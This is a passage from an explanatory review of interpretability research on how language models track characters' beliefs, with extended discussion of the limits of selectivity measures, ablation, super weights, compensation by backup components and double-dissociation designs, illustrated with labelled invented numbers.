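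This selector cannot be just a marker for "first" or "second", because the order of the two statements varied and such a marker would have selected the right colour only about half the time. The selector may help form the reference that a lookback then uses, but Steele and colleagues say testing this would require intervening on the queries and keys.

The selectors for belief and reality are largely separate. Using one selector for the other's task achieved at most 28% of the normal effect, and the closest directions between the two selectors are 74 to 79 degrees apart.

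### Is the fitted subspace the model's own mechanism?

Steele and colleagues warn that a subspace can pass a swap test without being the mechanism the model normally uses. Training searches a huge number of directions for one that changes the answer, and it may find one that is inactive in ordinary processing but affects the answer when overwritten.

They therefore also removed the selectors from ordinary runs without copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0%, and accuracy on reality questions fell from 100% to 2%. The model tended to give the competing answer, such as the real colour when the question was about Anna. Removing eight random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the selectors. The result was similar in Qwen2.5-7B, although that model had answered only 60% of the belief questions and 77%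 of the reality questions correctly before the removal.

Another check failed in the Qwen models. Copying the belief selector into a question that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answers. The researchers attribute this to slight differences between the copied activity and the model's normal activity at that point.

The slot's token can also carry information about belief, even though the slot is separate from the selector. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear classifier could tell perfectly from the vector at a colour word whether the word came from the statement about Anna's belief or the one about reality. This is unsurprising, because the statements begin with different words. But swapping the slot changed answers about both belief and reality, so the slot's effect did not depend on the information the classifier used.

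The texts are simple, and the selector experiments used only beliefs stated outright, so a model could answer by selecting the colour "according to Anna" without working out what she saw or predicting what she will do. Steele and colleagues also report, from a companion paper, that models use the same slot-and-selector format for counterfactuals, fiction and different times. This suggests that models have a general ability to keep several versions of the facts apart, and that tracking beliefs is one use of it.

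### Other head-level studies in 2026

Sahin's undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth addresses specialisation most directly. It studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models in which lookbacks appeared. Its matched prompts systematically vary what the character believes, the state of the physical world and the correct answer. This makes it possible to distinguish heads that detect a mismatch between belief and world from heads that prepare a particular answer.

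The thesis also identifies heads in later layers that retrieve the answer, after middle-layer heads track mismatches in both beliefs and photographs. This retrieval fits the last step that Prakash and colleagues described. The model may reuse a general mechanism for detecting when a representation no longer matches reality. Sahin concludes that it has neither memorised familiar false-belief stories nor developed machinery specifically for minds. A single thesis can't settle the question, but its photograph condition provides the control that the other swap experiments lack.

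The mismatch heads may also fill a gap in the proposed lookup procedure. Nothing in CausalToM's stories becomes outdated, so they could not have revealed such heads. In the texts that state both Anna's belief and the cup's real colour, the two always differ, so there were no matching cases to compare with the mismatches.

*Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for discovering how models work, comes closer to proposing machinery specific to beliefs. It reports separate heads for a model's own beliefs and for beliefs it attributes to others. The system classifies each question and amplifies the matching heads to improve the answer. Separate heads for other people's beliefs would fit the separate selectors for belief and reality, but would not by themselves show specialisation for minds, because an outdated map can also disagree with what the model takes to be true.

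Researchers have also begun to study beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. In a preliminary test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Steele and colleagues found that questions about these nested beliefs use the same value slot as simpler questions. In Qwen2.5-14B, they found a separate selector for the nested belief.

Models can also take a shortcut on nested questions, because the answer is often the same as what Ben himself thinks or what is actually true. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) therefore separates questions that such shortcuts can solve from those they can't. It analyzes Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B by swapping internal states and blocking attention from the question and answer to one paragraph of the story. A paragraph counts as critical if blocking attention to it reduces the probability of the model's original answer to less than about 37% of its previous value.

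## What selectivity and damage show in neural networks generally

Research on belief-sensitive units and weights rests on the assumptions that units matter for what they respond to, and that a part serves a task if damaging it worsens performance on that task. Researchers have tested both assumptions in image classifiers and in language models doing simpler tasks, and found neither reliable. Selective units are sometimes unimportant, and a few weights are needed for almost everything a model does.

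### Selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the first assumption in three kinds of image classifier. For each unit, they compared its average activity for its preferred class, $\mu_{max}$, with its average for all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

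A unit with activity 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and a unit that is active only for cats has a selectivity of 1. The researchers then silenced the units one at a time. In a network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted how much damage silencing a unit did (a rank correlation of 0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, silencing more selective units tended to do less damage (−0.428). Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

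These results concern selectivity for classes such as "cat". Morcos and colleagues did not test more specific features and say it is unclear whether the results would extend to them.

They also measured damage over all classes together, which can hide a specific loss. In a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes, losing the ability to recognise one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units matter for particular classes, even when removing them barely changes overall accuracy. Single units were also more specialised in this way than random directions in the same layer.

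However, when a unit is silenced, the class that loses accuracy is not always the one the unit responds to most strongly. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews such experiments and reports that silencing class-selective units can lower accuracy on some classes and raise it on others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. In the localiser studies, scores similarly fell on false-belief questions and rose slightly on true-belief questions.

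Selectivity can nevertheless lead researchers to important units. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether factual statements were true. They first noticed a few feed-forward neurons because these separated true from false statements most sharply. One neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct accounted for 53% of the model's preference for the right verdict, and pairs of neurons in the other three models accounted for 54% to 57%. So a language model can concentrate a distinction in very few neurons. But these neurons also directly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so they may help produce the answer rather than determine whether the statement is true.

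### How one unit can serve several features

Superposition lets a model store more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. The following invented example fits three features into two units:

| Feature present in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: someone is speaking | 1 | 0 |
| B: a belief is out of date | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C: a list has begun | −0.5 | −0.87 |

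Later layers can check whether a feature is present by taking the inner product of the activity with that feature's row. If only one feature is present, the result is 1 for that feature and −0.5 for the other two. If A and B are both present, their rows add up to (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C, so A and B can still be identified. If all three are present, their rows cancel out. The scheme therefore works only when few of the features occur together.

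Suppose a researcher compares stories with only feature B to stories with none of the features. Unit 2 differs most between them, so the researcher silences it. Features B and C then both produce (−0.5, 0), and the model can no longer tell an outdated belief from a list. Unit 2 is selective for beliefs in this comparison, but silencing it damages the handling of lists as much as the use of beliefs.

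If the researcher instead subtracts the part of the activity along direction B, an outdated belief leaves no trace, while A and C still give 0.75 when they are present. So beliefs could still have a separate direction even if silencing units damages performance on both belief stories and other texts. Superposition is less of a problem for the small subspaces that Steele and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues found, because they are evidence about directions.

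Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding such directions. They express a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, so they could in principle give B its own direction even though no unit is devoted to it. Sparse probes are classifiers restricted to a few units or directions. Either method could find units or directions that distinguish false-belief stories from true-belief ones, but researchers would still have to remove or swap them to show that the model uses them.

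Gao, Rajaram and colleagues warn in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits found with learned directions may partly reflect the chosen method. They instead trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in 1,000 nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. These sets had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Ordinary training apparently spreads even simple skills across many connections.

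One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The four main components for this task have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the task uses only nine. Damaging these components could therefore affect other behaviour, even in a model trained to have few connections.

### A single weight that almost every text needs

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a weight in Llama-7B whose removal ruins the model. Removing 7,000 other weights, the largest in the model, does much less harm:

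| Llama-7B | Average accuracy, seven tests | LAMBADA | WinoGrande | Perplexity, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 5.67 |
| One weight removed | 35.1% | 0.5% | 56.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 69.9% | 69.1% | 6.08 |

The weight is in the last matrix of an early feed-forward block. It multiplies an activation that is already large, which gives one coordinate of the running vector an enormous value that persists to the end of the model. Without the weight, the model gives more probability to common function words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%, whereas the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9%.

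The damage is very uneven, although nobody would call this weight specialised. A model can fall to zero on LAMBADA, which requires the exact last word of a passage, but still get 50% on WinoGrande by guessing between two options. Someone who had only these two tests could easily make the mistake of concluding that the weight is responsible for finding words in a passage. Researchers could make the same error when they compare theory-of-mind stories that require a particular word, such as "drawer", with multiple-choice exams.

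Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published positions in five models and confirmed the collapse in all of them. In five other models, removing the largest weights instead had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but the different selection method could explain the null results, since the super weight in Llama-7B is not its largest weight. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar concentration at a larger scale. In models that send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks, or experts, a very small number of experts is pivotal.

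Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether such positions depend on the text, and found that in OLMo-1B the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes of activity in all 1,000 Wikipedia samples. When they trained only the model's 4,096 largest weights, its accuracy on a science quiz fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen positions in the matrices that contain most of the large weights raised accuracy from 61% to 64%. Weights that are essential to a model can therefore be poor ones to train when teaching it a skill.

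Llama3-8B was among the models that collapsed, and Wu and colleagues altered weights in the same model. Perplexity rose by only 21% in their experiment, so they can't have overwritten the model's super weight. They may well have excluded it when they subtracted a general-text mask from the set of weights to alter. That mask should include the super weight, because the model needs it to process almost any text.

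### Large queries and keys

Some components affect the use of context more than the recall of facts, which is closer to what the theory-of-mind experiments found. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin and colleagues study coordinates of queries and keys that are more than five times as large as the average in their head. These occur near the same places in different heads, mostly in slowly rotating pairs. The researchers replaced the largest values with an average while the model read the prompt, and in a control experiment replaced the smallest values instead. The table shows some of their results for Llama3-8B:

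| Task | Intact | Largest values replaced | Smallest values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a six-digit number in a short text | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Solve a maths problem stated in words | 76.9% | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | 95.4% | 11.0% | 95.4% |
| Answer questions about where cities are | 99.4% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Answer questions about art | 93.5% | 64.0% | 93.0% |

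Jin and colleagues conclude that large values matter for understanding a text and much less for recalling facts learned in training. The film review results suggest some of the damage is more basic than a loss of understanding. A model that could no longer judge a review should still get about half of them right, so a score of 11% probably means the model mostly failed to give either answer. Perplexity on this task also rose to about 80.

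A second experiment is more persuasive because damage improved the answers. The researchers told the model that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, and then asked whether it was still in the United States. The intact models scored about 50% when given misleading statements like this. Disrupting the large values raised their scores well above that, apparently because the models ignored the statement and relied on what they had learned in training. General damage would not normally raise scores, although a new tendency to answer "yes" might, depending on the mix of questions.

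These results make it plausible that the ToM-sensitive weights serve a general purpose. In Llama3-8B, those weights cluster around the query coordinates where activity is largest. If altering them weakens the same mechanism, the model should get worse at using any text it is given, including a story about James. This would also explain why Wu and colleagues saw smaller losses on exam questions about global facts than on moral scenarios, without assuming that the moral scenarios require theory of mind.

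However, the two interventions differ greatly in strength. Jin and colleagues replaced the largest values outright, while the altered weights shortened the average query by only 1.5%. The link is a reasonable inference from the location of the weights, but nobody has shown that the two interventions impair the same computation.

### What the general mask can remove

The subtraction can miss weights that retrieve words from earlier in a text, whatever the subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grammar weight has a squared gradient of 0.1 at every token, while a retrieval weight has a squared gradient of 1 at tokens that need an earlier word and 0 elsewhere. If 2% of the tokens in web text are of this kind, the weights score as follows:

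| | Score on web text | Score on the last token of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar weight | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Retrieval weight | 0.02 | 1 |

With a cut-off of 0.05 for both masks, the subtraction removes the grammar weight but keeps the retrieval weight, even though retrieval has nothing to do with beliefs. A better general mask would score web text only at tokens that a model can't predict without the earlier text, such as a rare name that appeared two paragraphs before. If altering the remaining weights still damaged answers about James, ordinary retrieval would be a less likely explanation.

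### When other parts hide the damage

A small effect from damage is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers remove one attention layer from a language model, another layer can do this, even if the model was trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, so it might be expected to encourage backups.

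The best-known example involves GPT-2 small and sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help produce "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

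A backup that does nothing until another part fails looks irrelevant in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each candidate $u$ twice, once with the main set $S$ in place and once with it gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect}(u \text{ after removing } S) - \text{effect}(u \text{ in the intact model})$$

This score distinguished the eight known backups from other heads with an accuracy of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.67. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and effect on the model's output, accuracy fell to 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

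Part of the compensation may come from normalisation, which rescales the running vector before later parts use it. Suppose two parts contribute 3 and 4 along separate coordinates, and both coordinates raise the score for "drawer". The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), which adds 1.4 to the score. Removing the first part leaves (0, 4), which rescales to (0, 1) and adds 1. The score therefore falls by 0.4, but would have fallen by 0.6 if the vector were still divided by 5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this effect can offset around 30% of what a removed head contributed directly, on the tokens where the head matters most.

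Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent repair after damage comes from opposition between neurons that was already present, not from other parts switching on or taking over. In their account, some neurons constantly offset part of the main neurons' contribution. If the main neuron contributes 5 to the right answer and an opposing neuron contributes −2, the total is 3. Removing the main neuron's signal also removes the opposition to it, so the total falls to 0, a loss of 3 rather than 5.

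They tested this by changing the main signal in steps. Let $\lambda$ be 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it carries no information and −1 when it has the value for the opposite verdict. Within this range, a later neuron's contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ means that the neuron opposes the signal. Of 81 later components, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a positive one. The researchers chose these components for their links to words about truth, so the proportions do not describe models in general. The researchers attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 30%, because the two are shares of different quantities, measured in different components.

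Whichever explanation is right, the damage from removing a part, including a belief unit, can understate what the part did. To test for this, researchers could silence the units chosen with belief stories and then look for others that become important for questions about James only after that. If they found some, the model would rely on the selected units more than the first experiment indicated.

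### Why zero is not always neutral

Silencing can also overstate a part's importance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a unit has activity 6 when a character's belief is false and 4 when it is true. Its midpoint is 5. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, setting the unit to $v$ in a false-belief story gives

$$\lambda = \frac{v - 5}{6 - 5}$$

so a value of 5 gives 0 and removes the information. A value of 4 gives −1, the normal value for a true belief. But setting the unit to zero gives −5, far beyond anything the unit does in these stories. If later layers respond in proportion, the model will treat every belief as true. Its score on false-belief questions will fall, and its score on true-belief questions may rise.

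The localiser studies found this pattern, but general damage can also produce it. Researchers therefore can't tell from a higher score on true-belief questions whether they pushed a real belief unit too far or changed units that have nothing to do with beliefs. Setting the units midway between their values in matched stories would be a fairer test. Setting them to their average over unrelated text might not be, because in this example that average could take any value.

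Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage in their networks than setting them to their average. Those units could not be negative and were often exactly zero, so zero was probably an ordinary value for them. For the large query and key values, the choice of replacement value hardly mattered. Llama3-8B scored 4.0% on the maths problems with the average, 1.6% with zero and 2.7% with the minimum.

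Wu and colleagues averaged weights rather than activity, so their alterations can still produce queries and keys that never occur in the intact model.

### Two masks, two tasks, four results

Neuropsychologists usually deal with such ambiguities by looking for a double dissociation, in which two patients have opposite impairments. If one patient can no longer recognise faces but can still recognise tools, faces may simply be harder. If a second patient has trouble with tools but not with faces, difficulty alone can't explain both cases.

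Researchers could test a language model with two masks, one made from belief stories and one made from stories about objects in boxes. They would subtract each mask from the other, alter the model with one mask at a time, and give it new questions of both kinds. Wu and colleagues altered the model using only the mask made from theory-of-mind stories, so their results cover half of this design.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. The intact model scores 80% on both kinds of question.

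| Possible outcome | Belief mask: belief questions | Belief mask: object questions | Object mask: belief questions | Object mask: object questions | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 50% | 78% | 77% | 52% | 53 |
| Shared weights | 52% | 50% | 54% | 51% | 1 |
| Belief questions are easier to disrupt | 50% | 70% | 55% | 72% | 3 |
| Belief questions also need object tracking | 50% | 78% | 52% | 50% | 30 |

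The last column measures how far the damage depends on matching the mask to the task. If $B$ is the score on belief questions, $O$ the score on object questions, and the subscript the mask, then

$$D = (O_{belief} - B_{belief}) + (B_{object} - O_{object})$$

Only the first row shows a double dissociation, which would support specialised weights. In the third row, both masks lower belief scores more than object scores, so belief questions are easier to disrupt. The belief mask would look specific if it were tested alone, because it lowers belief scores by 30 points and object scores by only 10.

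The fourth row may be the most realistic outcome for a model that has weights for beliefs. Damage to object tracking should lower scores on both belief and object questions, whereas the belief mask lowers only belief scores. This pattern would be evidence that the model has an additional component for beliefs, and the large fall in object scores under the object mask would show that damage can lower them.

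$D$ can also be high because one mask is weaker than the other. Suppose belief questions always lose three times as many points as object questions. If the belief mask lowers belief scores by 30 points and object scores by 10, and the object mask lowers them by 6 and 2, $D$ is 16 even though both masks do the same kind of damage. Researchers should therefore match the masks for overall damage, much as Gong and colleagues matched their sets of heads.

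The test also needs many questions. With 40 independent questions per result, $D$ has a standard error of up to 16 points, so even a value of 30 could be due to chance. With 400 questions, the standard error is at most 5 points.

Shared damage, as in the second row, would be evidence against separate weights but not against separate directions, because the same weights can contribute to several directions. Even a clear double dissociation would need a further control using questions about outdated photographs. If the belief mask lowered scores on those questions by 30 points as well, the weights would probably handle outdated records of any kind.
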